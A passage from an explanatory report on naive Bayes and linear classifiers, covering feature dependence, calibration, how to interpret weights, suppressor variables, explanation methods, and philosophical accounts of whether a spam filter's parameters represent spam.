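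So strong dependence isn't a reason to reject naive Bayes without testing it. But dependence sometimes harms its results severely, especially if the features repeat the same mistake. *BayesPath* (Wong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses cancer from microscope slides. One AI model describes up to 26 views of a slide, and another scores how well each description supports each possible diagnosis. In a task with 30 cancer types, 44% of the views favoured lung adenocarcinoma, which was the correct diagnosis for only 5% of the slides.

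When the team combined the views with naive Bayes, each repeat of the mistake counted as new evidence, and accuracy averaged 36% across the cancer types. They then averaged the likelihood ratios instead of multiplying them, so that similar views together counted at most once, and accuracy rose to 73%. In another test, on this task and two similar ones, they gave naive Bayes sixteen copies of one view, which changed between 31% and 59% of its answers.

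### What the parameters can't describe

Dependence between features can also be part of what defines a category. For example, a category might contain only the items that have both of two features, with all four combinations equally common. Outside the category, each feature then appears in one item out of three, and the two are dependent because they never appear together. Naive Bayes rejects any item that lacks either feature, since every item in the category has both. For an item with both, it compares 1/4 × 1 × 1 with 3/4 × 1/3 × 1/3, which gives odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. The correct probability is 100%, but every decision is right. Domingos and Pazzani prove that naive Bayes learns any such "all of these" category perfectly when every combination is equally common in the training data. The same is true of "at least one of these" categories.

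Naive Bayes can fail on categories of the form "at least m of n features", even though these have a linear boundary. For "at least 8 of 25", a linear classifier can give each feature a weight of 1 and use a constant of −7.5. Naive Bayes wrongly accepts items with 6 or 7 true features, even when it trains on all 33.6 million combinations of the 25 features.

The counts show where the boundary goes wrong. Nearly 98% of the combinations have at least 8 true features, so the base rate strongly favours the category. Each feature is true in 50.5% of the items inside and 26.2% of those outside. Converting these numbers to a weighted sum gives

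score = −6.20 + 1.06 × (number of true features)

The score becomes positive at 5.9 true features instead of between 7 and 8, where it should. Naive Bayes wrongly accepts 91% of the items outside the category, but its overall accuracy is still 98%, mostly because there are so few of these items.

The 25 weights are equal, as they should be, and only the constant is wrong. Domingos and Pazzani therefore added the constant that gave the highest accuracy on the training data. This produced perfect results for every "m of n" category they tested, with n up to 17. On a mushroom data set, the same adjustment raised accuracy from 93.9% to 96.2%.

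No choice of constant can help if only the combination of features provides evidence. The word "attached" has a weight of zero because it occurs in 30 of the 100 spam messages and 30 of the 100 legitimate ones. Suppose the filter also checks for an attached file, which 30 messages in each category have. In the legitimate mail, these are the same 30 messages that contain the word, but in the spam they are 30 different ones.

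| | Spam | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Word and file | 0 | 30 |
| Word only | 30 | 0 |
| File only | 30 | 0 |
| Neither | 40 | 70 |

Suppose a message with exactly one of two features is always spam, and a message with both is always legitimate. Naive Bayes can still give each feature a weight of zero, so that neither affects the filter's decision. A zero weight in naive Bayes means only that the feature provides no evidence by itself.

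The extreme case is exclusive-or, a category that contains an item if exactly one of two features is true. If all four combinations are equally common, each feature is true in half of the items inside the category and half of those outside. Naive Bayes therefore gives every feature a weight of zero and every item even odds, although the two features together determine whether an item is in the category. No linear classifier can represent this category from the two features alone, but a support vector machine with a suitable kernel can.

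Joining the two features into one solves the problem. The joined feature has four possible values, and naive Bayes stores a probability for each. In Domingos and Pazzani's experiment, which also included six irrelevant features, this raised accuracy from 46.1% to 100%. These probabilities are as easy to check by counting as the old ones, but there can be too many of them. Joining ten words gives 1,024 combinations, most of which would never occur in 200 messages.

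The most dependent features aren't always the best ones to join. In another experiment with artificial data, naive Bayes was 92.8% accurate. Joining the two most dependent features reduced this to 90.1%, while joining the two least dependent ones increased it to 96.9%. The useful pair was the one whose combination mattered for the category, and a search based on accuracy found it every time.

### Overconfidence and recalibration

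A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 90% of the messages it rates as 90% likely to be spam are spam. Double counting usually makes naive Bayes overconfident, and the problem gets worse as the number of features grows. Paul Bennett found in *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes' Posterior Estimates* (2000) that the estimates for text approach 0 or 1 exponentially as documents get longer.

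Suppose each word in a message adds an average of 0.1 to the log odds of spam. A 20-word message then has a total of 2, which is a probability of 0.88, and a 100-word message has a total of 10, which is a probability of 0.99995. If the extra 80 words mostly repeat the same sales pitch, they add much less evidence than this increase implies. The 0.99995 may therefore reflect the length of the message more than how likely it is to be spam.

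The effect can be large in medical data. In *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, Garcia, Noriega de la Colina and colleagues (2026) trained naive Bayes on three data sets and measured the calibration slope, which compares the predicted log odds with the outcomes. The ideal slope is 1, and a slope of 0.5 means the predicted log odds are about twice as large as they should be. The slopes were 0.53 for diabetes, 0.50 for heart disease and 0.16 for breast cancer.

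The breast cancer model was still the best of the three at ranking patients, giving a malignant sample a higher score than a benign one in 98.4% of pairs. Its average predicted risk was 36.8%, close to the actual rate of 37.3%, but its individual probabilities were far too extreme. Double counting is a likely cause, because the model's 30 measurements include radius, perimeter and area, which carry much the same information.

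Whether poor calibration matters depends on how people use the output. Monti and Cooper (1999), in *A Bayesian Network Classifier that Combines a Finite Mixture Model and a Naive Bayes Model*, note that it is not a problem if the harm from each kind of mistake is known and fixed, but that calibration can matter as much as accuracy if the harm is unknown or varies from case to case. For example, one user might want the filter to delete a message only if it is at least 95% likely to be spam. The filter would then keep the example message at 0.905 but delete it at 0.983, although only a redundant word separates the two cases.

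Recalibration is a common remedy. It uses items with known outcomes to fit a curve that maps the classifier's probabilities to more realistic ones. Garcia and colleagues did this and brought the slopes up to between 0.83 and 0.97. The curve can correct overconfidence and move a misplaced cut-off, but it normally preserves the order of the scores and can't recover evidence missing from them. In the exclusive-or example, all items start with the same score, so recalibration can't separate them.

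A single curve also can't separate scores that contain double counting from scores that don't. Suppose one message contains "free" and "offer", and another contains two independent words that each have a ratio of 6. Naive Bayes gives both messages a ratio of 36, which is right for the second and six times too high for the first. Any curve that depends only on the score applies the same correction to both.

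*Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) describes a way to reduce this problem by dividing the items into groups by their features and recalibrating each group separately. For naive Bayes, this method did at least as well on every data set as Platt scaling, which fits one S-shaped curve to all the items. Isotonic regression, which also fits a single curve, did better than the trees on three data sets but worse on many others.

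Recalibration doesn't make the individual weights more accurate either. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds score by one number and adds another, so it rescales every weight by the same factor. If it halves the score, "free" and "offer" get 0.90 each, and together they add the correct 1.79. But the weight for the absence of "meeting" also drops, from 0.46 to 0.23, even though it wasn't double counted. Correcting the duplicates without changing the weight for "meeting" requires fitting the weights jointly, so that each can change by a different amount, as logistic regression does.

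## What does a weight mean when all the weights are fitted together?

If the features are conditionally independent, logistic regression ends up with the same weights as naive Bayes. For example, when "free" and "meeting" are independent within spam and within legitimate mail, it learns the same weights of 2.60 and −2.54, even though it never counts either word separately.

If the words depend on one another, naive Bayes and logistic regression usually give them different weights, because the weights are based on different comparisons. The naive Bayes weight of "free" compares all the mail that contains the word with all the mail that doesn't, while the logistic regression weight compares messages that differ in that word but agree on every other feature.

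### Holding the other words fixed

Suppose a filter checks only for "free" and "delivery". As before, 60 of 100 spam messages and 10 of 100 legitimate ones contain "free". "Delivery" occurs only in messages that also contain "free", and most of the legitimate ones come from online shops.

| Message contains | Spam | Legitimate | Odds of spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| "free" and "delivery" | 30 | 8 | 3.75 |
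| "free" only | 30 | 2 | 15 |
| neither | 40 | 90 | 0.44 |

"Delivery" appears in 30% of the spam and 8% of the legitimate mail, so naive Bayes gives it a linear weight of +1.60. Logistic regression has three parameters to fit to three kinds of message, so it can match the odds exactly. Its constant is −0.81, and its weights are 3.52 for "free" and −1.39 for "delivery".

Both weights for "delivery" are correct, even though they have opposite signs. Messages with the word are more likely to be spam than messages without it (79% compared with 43%). But among messages that contain "free", the odds of spam are only a quarter as high for those that also contain "delivery". Someone who read −1.39 as a description of spam would conclude that "delivery" is rare in spam, when it is almost four times as common there as in legitimate mail.

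The weight of "free" has also changed, from 2.60 to 3.52, although the word is as common as before. The weight now compares messages that contain only "free" with messages that contain neither word. A fitted weight therefore has a definite meaning only when we know which other features are in the model.

The training data sometimes doesn't contain the comparison that a weight describes. No training message contains "delivery" without "free", but the model still gives such a message a score of −0.81 − 1.39 = −2.20, or a 10% probability of spam. This estimate relies entirely on the assumption that "delivery" has the same effect whether or not "free" is present.

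### What joint fitting gains and costs

Logistic regression's advantage when data are plentiful follows from the formula it shares with naive Bayes. Ng and Jordan point out that a method that looks for the linear classifier with the fewest errors can't do worse in the long run than naive Bayes, which also picks a linear classifier but may not pick the best one.

They also work out how much more data joint fitting needs. With n features, logistic regression needs a number of examples roughly proportional to n to get close to its lowest error, while naive Bayes can get close to its own lowest error with a number proportional to the logarithm of n. If a filter went from 500 to 1,000 features, the number of examples would double for logistic regression and rise by about 11% for naive Bayes. For naive Bayes, extra words only add more estimates that could be far off by chance. The result requires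 that a fixed share of the features carry evidence and that the dependence between them isn't too strong.

Ng and Jordan's proof assumed that logistic regression directly minimises the number of mistakes, which it doesn't do in practice. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* drops this assumption and extends the result to more than two categories. It also reports 14 comparisons using features from seven pretrained image-recognition networks on two image datasets. Naive Bayes approached its lowest error with less data than logistic regression did in all 14, and it was also more accurate in about half of them when data were scarce.

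The proofs for naive Bayes work by showing that every stored probability soon gets close to its final value. There can be no such general guarantee for fitted weights, because even unlimited data may not determine them.

### Dividing a weight between copies

"Offer" occurs in exactly the same messages as "free", so their weights affect the score of a training message only through their sum. Any two weights that add up to 2.60 fit the training mail equally well. Which two we choose matters only for messages that contain one word without the other, and the training mail has none. The probabilities in this table are for messages without "meeting".

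| Weight of "free" | Weight of "offer" | Probability of spam with both words | Probability of spam with "free" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.60 | 0 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| 1.30 | 1.30 | 0.905 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 2.60 | 0.905 | 0.41 |
| 10 | −7.40 | 0.905 | 0.9999 |

The software still has to return one answer. If training starts with both weights at zero, every correction changes them by the same amount, so each ends up at 1.30. Most programs also add a penalty for large weights, known as regularisation, to keep the model from fitting accidents of the training set. The most common penalty, called ridge or L2, is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Giving one word the whole 2.60 makes this sum 6.76, while an even split makes it 3.38, so ridge prefers the even split. (It also pulls the total somewhat below 2.60.)

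Another penalty, called the lasso or L1, adds up the absolute values of the weights. The sum is 2.60 for each of the first three rows of the table, so the lasso penalizes them equally. If the words are near copies instead of exact ones, it often keeps the slightly better predictor and sets the other weight to zero. If "offer" gets a weight of 0 this way, the reason is that "free" already supplies the same evidence, though a reader might conclude that "offer" is irrelevant to spam.

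When two words nearly always occur together, the data do favour one split of the weight between them, but only weakly. Suppose "free" occurs in 60 spam messages and 10 legitimate ones, and "offer" occurs in the same messages except two of the spam and one of the legitimate ones. Fitting these two words alone without a penalty gives "free" a weight of 1.50 and "offer" 1.17. If "offer" had been missing from one spam message instead of two, the weights would be 0.81 and 1.88. Changing one message reverses which word has the larger weight, but the total only moves from 2.67 to 2.69. This problem, which statisticians call collinearity, makes the separate weights unreliable but hardly affects the predictions for ordinary mail.

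The statistician Leo Breiman described a more general problem in his 2001 essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables for a model from 30 candidates. Many of the resulting models may be almost exactly as accurate as the best one, but each implies a different answer about which variables matter. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events.

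For example, one team might build a spam filter that uses "free" and leaves out "offer", and another might do the reverse. The filters would be equally accurate, so we can't tell from accuracy which word is more important. It is safer to rely on what all the good models share, such as the combined weight of the two words.

### Units

The size of a weight also depends on the units of its feature. In the earlier example with bell curves, capitals had a weight of 0.1 per percentage point. If the filter recorded the share of capitals as a fraction between 0 and 1, the weight would be 10 and every prediction would stay the same. Ranked by weight, capitals would be far below "free" (2.60) when measured in percentage points and far above it when measured as a fraction.

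A common remedy is to multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its feature. Across all the training mail, the standard deviation is about 11.2 percentage points for capitals and 0.48 for "free", so the rescaled weights are 1.12 and 1.24. These are easier to compare, but they depend on how much each feature varies in the training mail. A rare word has a small standard deviation and so a small rescaled weight, even if it nearly determines the classification of the few messages that contain it.

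Units can even affect the predictions of a model with a penalty. A weight of 10 adds 100 to the sum of squares, and a weight of 0.1 adds 0.01. Ridge therefore penalises the effect of capitals 10,000 times as heavily when the filter records them as fractions. This is why people usually put all the features on a common scale before fitting.

### A large weight on a feature without evidence

Every feature with a large weight in the examples so far was associated with spam, but joint fitting can also give a large weight to a feature that has no association with the category. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) discusses this problem in brain research. Researchers often train a linear classifier to distinguish two mental states, then treat the recording channels with the largest weights as the places where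 brain activity differs.

Their example has two channels and two equally common conditions. Channel 1 averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while channel 2 averages 0 in both. Within each condition, channel 1 has a variance of 1.02 and channel 2 a variance of 0.15. The covariance between them, which measures how they vary together, is −0.30. All the noise is bell-shaped, so linear discriminant analysis gives the best possible classifier. Its weights are the inverse of the covariance matrix times the difference between the averages, which is 3 for channel 1 and 0 for channel 2:

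determinant = 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063

weight of channel 1 = 3 × 0.15 / 0.063 = 7.14

weight of channel 2 = 3 × 0.30 / 0.063 = 14.29

Channel 2 gets twice the weight of channel 1, although its values have the same distribution in both conditions, because it can be used to cancel some of the noise in channel 1. Within a condition, when channel 2 is one unit above its average, channel 1 is on average two units below its own (−0.30/0.15 = −2). Adding twice channel 2 to channel 1 therefore removes the part of the noise that can be predicted from channel 2. The difference between the conditions stays the same, but the noise variance falls from 1.02 to 0.42.

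Gaussian naive Bayes fits each channel separately. It gives channel 1 a weight of 3/1.02 = 2.94 and channel 2 a weight of 0.

| | Weight of channel 1 | Weight of channel 2 | Correlation of score with condition | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 2.94 | 0 | 0.83 | 6.9% |
| Joint weights | 7.14 | 14.29 | 0.92 | 1.0% |

Channel 2 adds nothing to the naive Bayes score, so the model doesn't count any evidence twice and isn't overconfident here. Its probabilities are exactly right given channel 1 alone. But it makes almost seven times as many errors because it can't use channel 2 to remove the noise.

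A feature like channel 2 is a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the category but gets a weight because it cancels noise in another feature. Message length could be a suppressor in a spam filter that counts the capital letters in a message instead of calculating their share. Long messages contain more capitals, whether or not they are spam. If spam and legitimate mail are equally long on average, length is no evidence for either, but it should still get a negative weight to correct the count.

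Medical data could contain suppressors too. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a disease that is equally common in men and women, and a blood marker or similar measurement whose normal level differs between them. A good classifier subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so sex gets a weight. A doctor who saw this weight might wrongly conclude that one sex is more prone to the disease. It is hard to say how often this happens in practice, and Wilming and colleagues expect it to vary a lot between fields.

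### Turning a filter into a pattern

Haufe and colleagues call the weights of a linear classifier a *filter*, because they extract a signal from the data. They contrast it with a *pattern*, which describes how strongly each feature reflects that signal. In their example, the filter is proportional to (1, 2) and the pattern to (1, 0).

One can calculate the pattern from the filter and the covariances of the data. Let s be the score without its constant, and measure every feature from its average. For each feature xⱼ, we want the number aⱼ that best describes how the feature varies with the score:

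xⱼ = aⱼs + remainder

The best aⱼ in the least-squares sense leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with s. Taking the covariance of both sides with s then gives

Cov(xⱼ, s) = aⱼ Var(s)

The score is a weighted sum of the features, so its covariance with xⱼ is the weighted sum of their covariances with xⱼ. For two features this gives

aⱼ = [w₁ Cov(xⱼ, x₁) + w₂ Cov(xⱼ, x₂)] / Var(s)

In general, the pattern is the covariance matrix times the weights, divided by the variance of the score. The covariances here are for all the data together, not for each condition separately. The variance of channel 1 is therefore 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27, and the other entries stay the same. With weights of 1 and 2, the numerators are

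channel 1: 1 × 3.27 + 2 × (−0.30) = 2.67

channel 2: 1 × (−0.30) + 2 × 0.15 = 0

The variance of the score is also 2.67, so the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly shows that only channel 1 differs between the conditions.

The same conversion would correct the misleading sign of "delivery". Messages with that word have a score of 1.32, and the others average −0.12. The word therefore covaries positively with the score and has a positive value in the pattern, even though its weight is −1.39.

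The conversion requires data as well as weights, but the data don't need labels, so someone with a trained filter could do it using a sample of unlabelled mail. The weights alone don't show whether channel 2 carries a signal or cancels noise. A filter can be read directly as a pattern if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, which Haufe and colleagues say is hardly ever true of brain recordings.

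The quality of the pattern also depends on the quality of the score. If we apply the conversion to the naive Bayes weights, which are proportional to (1, 0), the numerators are 3.27 and −0.30. Channel 2 now has a nonzero value in the pattern although its weight in the filter is zero. This happens because the naive Bayes score still contains the noise that the two channels share. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend checking how accurate a classifier is before interpreting its pattern.

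Covariance measures only linear relationships, so it can miss a feature that matters only in combination with another, as in exclusive-or. It also can't separate two processes that occur together. If spam campaigns always ran at weekends, a pattern for spam would also include features of weekend mail.

For linear discriminant analysis without a penalty, the pattern is proportional to the difference between the category averages. Anyone with labelled data can calculate that one feature at a time without training a classifier. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the equivalence isn't exact for classifiers that have penalties or that, like logistic regression, minimise something other than squared error. Naive Bayes stores these averages, so its parameters are in this sense closer to a pattern than to a filter. This is one reason they are easier to read as a description of the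 data.

### Can a penalty make the weights readable?

One might hope that a penalty would remove the weights of suppressors. In a penalised form of linear discriminant analysis, one adds a number λ to every variance before calculating the weights. In the two-channel example, the weights are then in the ratio 0.15 + λ to 0.30:

| λ | Weight of channel 2 for each unit on channel 1 | Correlation of score with condition |
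|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.85 |

A stronger penalty makes the filter look more like the pattern, but here it also makes the classifier worse. The size of the second weight depends on λ, which people usually choose to improve accuracy on new data, not to make the weights easier to interpret.

Haufe and colleagues also tested penalties in a simulation with 64 channels arranged in a square. The signal was in the two left corners and a much stronger source of noise was in the two upper corners, so the upper right corner contained only noise. Across 100 data sets of 1,000 examples each, the weights of ordinary logistic regression had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern, compared with 0.65 for the lasso and 0.76 for ridge. After conversion, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99 for all three.

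Penalties therefore helped, but much less than conversion did. All three sets of weights were large in the upper right corner, and they were so consistent across data sets that a significance test would have found them different from zero. Such a test can show that a weight isn't an accident of the sample, but not that the feature is associated with the category.

The weights also varied much more between data sets than the patterns did. The signal stayed the same and only the noise changed, so the best way to cancel the noise changed too. Similarly, two spam filters trained on different people's mail might have quite different weights even if the spam were the same.

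The simulation had plenty of data and followed the linear model that the conversion assumes. In real brain recordings nobody knows the true pattern, so Haufe and colleagues used physical plausibility as an indirect check. They took five rhythms from the scalp recordings of a person resting with closed eyes and tested how well a single source in the brain could explain each one. The patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 with the signal such a source would produce, compared with 0.27 to 0.56 for the filters.

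### Do explanation methods avoid the problem?

Most methods for scoring how important each feature is to a classifier were developed with complicated models in mind. Wilming and colleagues tested a range of them on linear classifiers, using artificial 8 × 8 images with the same arrangement of signal and noise. They counted a pixel as important only if its value was statistically associated with the category, and measured how often each method ranked an important pixel above an unimportant one. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure.

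At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. The scores for LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one item, levelled off at about 0.6, as did the scores for two methods that shuffle a feature's values among the items and measure the loss of accuracy. The pattern method and three related methods approached a perfect score.

The pattern method's success isn't surprising, because the benchmark scores methods on the association that covariance measures. But the experiment shows that many popular methods assign importance to suppressors even when the classifier is linear and highly accurate.

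Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the scores algebraically for two features, one of them a suppressor. LIME, shuffling and the standard versions of SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features, all gave the suppressor some importance whenever the noise in the features was correlated. Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to an item that would alter the decision, did too. The pattern method and several others that use the relationships between features in the data gave it exactly zero. The algebra covers only a suppressor that is unrelated to the category. It isn't clear what the right score would be for one with a weak association of its own.

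A non-linear model has no single set of weights to convert. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposes a method called PatternLocal. It first approximates the model near one item with a linear formula, for example with LIME. It then converts the formula's weights into a pattern using the training data, giving more influence to examples near the item.

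They illustrate it with two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a category that depends on whether the signals have the same sign. The model's inputs are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where d is noise. The model can use x₃, a suppressor, to recover the signals as x₁ − x₃ and x₂ + x₃, then multiply them to check whether their signs match. For an item with x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0.5, the linear approximation has weights proportional to 1.5, 2.5 and 1. Because of the noise d, x₃ has a positive covariance with x₁ and an equal negative covariance with x₂. The covariance of x₃ with the local score is therefore proportional to 1.5 − 2.5 + 1 = 0, so the pattern gives the suppressor no importance.

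This calculation uses the covariances of the whole data set, although the method is meant to be local. In a very small, round neighbourhood, the features are almost uncorrelated and have almost equal variances, so the conversion barely changes the weights. The neighbourhood must be wide enough to show how the features are related, but narrow enough for the linear approximation to hold.

PatternLocal consistently did better than other methods on a benchmark of artificial images whose important pixels were known, after each method's settings had been tuned. It needs enough training examples similar to the item being explained, and these may be hard to find when the item is unusual.

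### Is the weight of a suppressor misleading?

One can defend the weight of 14.29 on channel 2 as a correct description of the classifier. If channel 2 rises by 0.1 and channel 1 stays the same, the log odds rise by 1.43. Shuffling the values of channel 2 among the items raises the error rate from 1.0% to 11.9%. That is worse than the 6.9% for a classifier that never had channel 2, because the shuffled values add noise instead of removing it. A method that reported no importance for channel 2 would hide these effects.

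Wilming and colleagues accept in their benchmark paper that knowing which features influence a model can be useful, such as for finding faults in it. They object that people usually take "important" to mean that a feature is related to the thing being predicted. The two sides can therefore disagree about which numbers count as an explanation even when they agree on all the numbers themselves.

The disagreement is easier to resolve if we separate the three questions raised at the start of the report. One is what the classifier does, which we can learn from the filter but not from the pattern alone. For an item with 1 on channel 1 and −0.6 on channel 2, the score is 7.14 − 8.57 = −1.43, so the classifier assigns it to the condition with the negative average. Someone who knew only the pattern would look at channel 1 and expect the other condition.

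The pattern and the counts or averages of naive Bayes are better guides to what the training data were like. They show that channel 2 was the same in both conditions and that "delivery" was more common in spam.

Neither the filter nor the pattern is enough to show what the category is like in the world. A pattern can reflect how someone collected the data, and an association doesn't show what causes what. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who needs to know where to cut without damaging a brain function. The filter could point to tissue unrelated to the function and miss tissue that matters to it. The pattern would be a better starting point, but it wouldn't prove that the function depends on the tissue it points to.

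Saying that a classifier "uses" a suppressor is also complicated. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) discusses a case where the first feature equals the target minus the second feature, and the second feature is unrelated to the target. Adding the two features gives the target exactly. The second feature has as large a weight as the first, but the output is statistically independent of it. Changing only the second feature changes the output, but when that feature varies naturally, the first varies in the opposite direction and the output stays the same.

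This matters for audits of discrimination. Suppose an employer uses a test on which one group scores five points lower than another, although both groups do the job equally well. A classifier that predicts job performance might add five points for members of the lower-scoring group. An auditor who found a weight on group membership might assume it was discriminatory and remove the weight, which would bring back the five-point disadvantage. But the same weight could also come from training data in which past managers had given one group better ratings than its work deserved. To tell these cases apart, the auditor would need to know how test scores, ratings and actual performance are related in each group, which the weights don't show.

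## In what sense do the parameters represent a category?

A spam filter's weight on the word "free" affects how it classifies a message, and someone who knows how the filter learned the weight can use it to infer something about the training mail. It is less clear whether the weight also represents spam, as a map represents a coastline. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) describes mental representations as entities inside a system that stand for other things, often outside it, and that help explain how the system performs a task. A spam filter has internal states and a task, though it has no mind.

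A spam filter's parameters might represent spam because they carry information about it, because they enable the filter to sort it correctly, or because they describe a typical spam message. Or they might only mark where the filter switches from one decision to the other, without representing spam at all.

### Carrying information

The philosopher Fred Dretske defines information strictly in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983). A signal carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so, given the signal, is 1. A fuel gauge's reading, for instance, carries the information that there is some fuel left only if that reading rules out an empty tank.

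By this standard, no word in the filter carries the information that a message is spam. The probability of spam is 0.857 given "free" and 0.905 given "free" without "meeting". Dretske rejects a lower threshold, such as 0.9, because two facts could each have a probability of 0.91 while their combination fell below 0.9. A signal could then carry each piece of information but not both together. Information could also be lost along a chain even though every link had passed it on. And any threshold below 1 seems arbitrary. Even if 94 of the 100 balls in a bag are red, nobody knows that a ball drawn unseen is red.

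In the training mail, "lottery" occurred in eight spam messages and no legitimate ones. That isn't enough for Dretske, who requires a lawful connection, because a pattern in eight messages could be a coincidence.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts from a weaker notion, "correlational information", which one thing carries about another if it changes the other's probability at all, as "free" does when it raises the probability of spam from 0.5 to 0.857. To be useful, the correlation must also hold in new cases for the same reason. Shea imagines a shade of green that indicates dangerous bacteria in meat and, by chance, an unrelated toxin in leaves. Someone who fell ill from green meat and then avoided green leaves would be right only by accident. Similarly, a filter trained on email might work on text messages, but the email counts give no reason to expect it.

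A word carries correlational information about too many categories for that information alone to determine what the word represents. In the earlier example with newsletters, "free" is six times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, but about 23 times as common in spam and newsletters together as in personal mail, so it is better evidence for "spam or newsletter" than for "spam". If a word represented whatever it was the best evidence for, "free" would represent bulk mail in general, and its presence in a newsletter would not be an error.

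### Can a filter misrepresent a message?

Many philosophers think that a state represents something only if it can misrepresent it. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan quotes Dretske as saying that this capacity "helps define the notion of interest". Information in Dretske's strict sense can't be false, so he traces the possibility of error to learning instead.

Adults teach a child what a bird is by showing examples of birds and other things and correcting the child's answers. Through this training, the child develops an internal state whose role is to carry the information that something is a bird. If the child later calls an aeroplane a bird, the same state has occurred without carrying that information, which Dretske counts as misrepresentation.

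Suppose a friend writes "Are you free for lunch?" and the filter flags the message as spam. This resembles the child's mistake, since people trained the filter with labelled examples and something other than spam has now produced the "spam" output. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a child can usually see that something is a bird, whereas the filter's three words were never enough to determine whether a training message was spam. In Dretske's strict sense, the information that the output was supposed to carry was never available.

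The other weakness is that the filter may have learned something different from what its trainers intended. Dretske asks why we say a child has learned to recognise water and not oxygen atoms, when all water contains oxygen. He answers that we can test the child with rust or air, which contain oxygen but aren't water, and the child won't call them water. The three-word filter fails this kind of test, because it flags every legitimate message that contains "free" and lacks "meeting", and it never flags spam without "free". It has become sensitive to a pattern of words, which it detects without error.

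A more accurate filter is more plausibly about spam. The filter that Sahami and colleagues built made very few mistakes on later mail, so it would do much better on Dretske's test. Dretske allows for approximate concepts that improve with time, so it may be best to say that a filter can be about spam to a greater or lesser degree.

Other philosophers have doubted the theory itself. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues that Dretske's later attempt to explain representation by combining reliable correlation with function fails, though he thinks parts of it point towards a better theory. Shea reports that one of Godfrey-Smith's objections is that natural selection often uses correlations much weaker than Dretske's. Successful spam filters also use such weak correlations.

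### Explaining success

In Shea's own theory, a system has a "task function" if it produces some outcome robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances, and the outcome has the right kind of history. For example, the system may have learned from feedback to produce the outcome, or been designed to produce it. An internal state represents a condition if its correlation with that condition directly explains how the system performs the task.

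He illustrates this with a device that moves along a line to a charging point. One internal state tracks the device's position. Another, t, varies at random until the device reaches the charger, and then stays fixed. The device subtracts its position from t and uses the difference to set its speed. The stored value of t represents the charger's location because the correlation between the two explains how the device gets there.

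The 60% for "free" is a similar stored value. It stays fixed while the filter combines it with the words of each new message. It correlates with the share of spam that contains "free", which helps explain why the filter sorts messages successfully. So there is good reason to think the parameter represents a fact about spam in general. The filter's score is a better candidate for representing that a particular message is spam.

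Shea suggests testing such claims by asking how performance would change if the correlation were stronger or weaker, though the test is fallible. Replacing the 60% with 5% would make the filter treat "free" as evidence against spam, and it would classify only about 84 of the 200 training messages correctly, down from 151. The 60% passes the test, but some parameters estimated from counts don't. On "at least m of n" categories, Domingos and Pazzani got better results with a different constant from the one the counts implied.

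On Shea's theory, the weights of logistic regression may be better candidates for representing something in their own right than the parameters of naive Bayes, even though the weights are harder to read. One of Shea's cases is ALCOVE, an artificial neural network that psychologists use to model how people sort objects. He says that its training creates a task function because it replaces connection weights that lead to wrong answers and keeps those that lead to right ones. Logistic regression learns in much the same way. Naive Bayes only counts, without feedback on how well it classifies, so its function has to come from the people who designed it or kept it because it worked. Shea accepts functions of this kind, but says that they depend on the designer's own mental states and so can't explain where meaning originally comes from.

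Robustness is also a problem for very small filters. Shea compares two flowers that close in the evening. If a flower responds only to temperature, he sees no need to say that it represents the time of day. If it responds to both temperature and light, it has two ways of tracking the same fact, and its internal states may well represent that fact. A filter that checked only for "free" would be like the flower that responds only to temperature.

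Even when a system has representations, mentioning them may explain very little. Shea thinks this is true of a thermostat with two sensors, and it seems true of the three-word filter. The filter blocked the lunch invitation because the message contained "free" and not "meeting", and that explanation is complete without adding that the filter misrepresented the message as spam. With 500 features, two blocked messages may have no words in common, and it becomes more useful to say that the filter represented both as spam.

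It can also be unclear which category a filter represents. Suppose the person who labelled the training mail marked every newsletter as spam by mistake. If the filter then flags a newsletter, it does what the training feedback rewarded but not what its designer wanted. Ridgeway's parole data have the same problem, because the labels record arrests but the aim is to predict crimes. Shea allows functions from different sources to conflict, so the theory doesn't always give a single answer about whether the filter has made an error.

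According to Shea, Egan would see less of a problem here because she regards this kind of content as a gloss that helps a theorist explain how a system performs a particular task. The same system could therefore have different contents in different settings. The three-word filter might sort chatty mail from business mail in another office without any change to its numbers. Shea replies that a system's setting is as real as its internal structure and can help determine what its states represent. Both views imply that someone who had only the numbers couldn't tell which category they represented.

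### Typical members, remembered examples and boundaries

The parameters of naive Bayes also describe what spam is usually like. According to the table, the most common kind of spam message contains "free" but not "meeting" or "attached", and makes up about 40% of spam. A weighted sum can't provide this description. If "the" occurred in 95% of both spam and legitimate mail, a typical spam message would contain it, but its weight would be zero.

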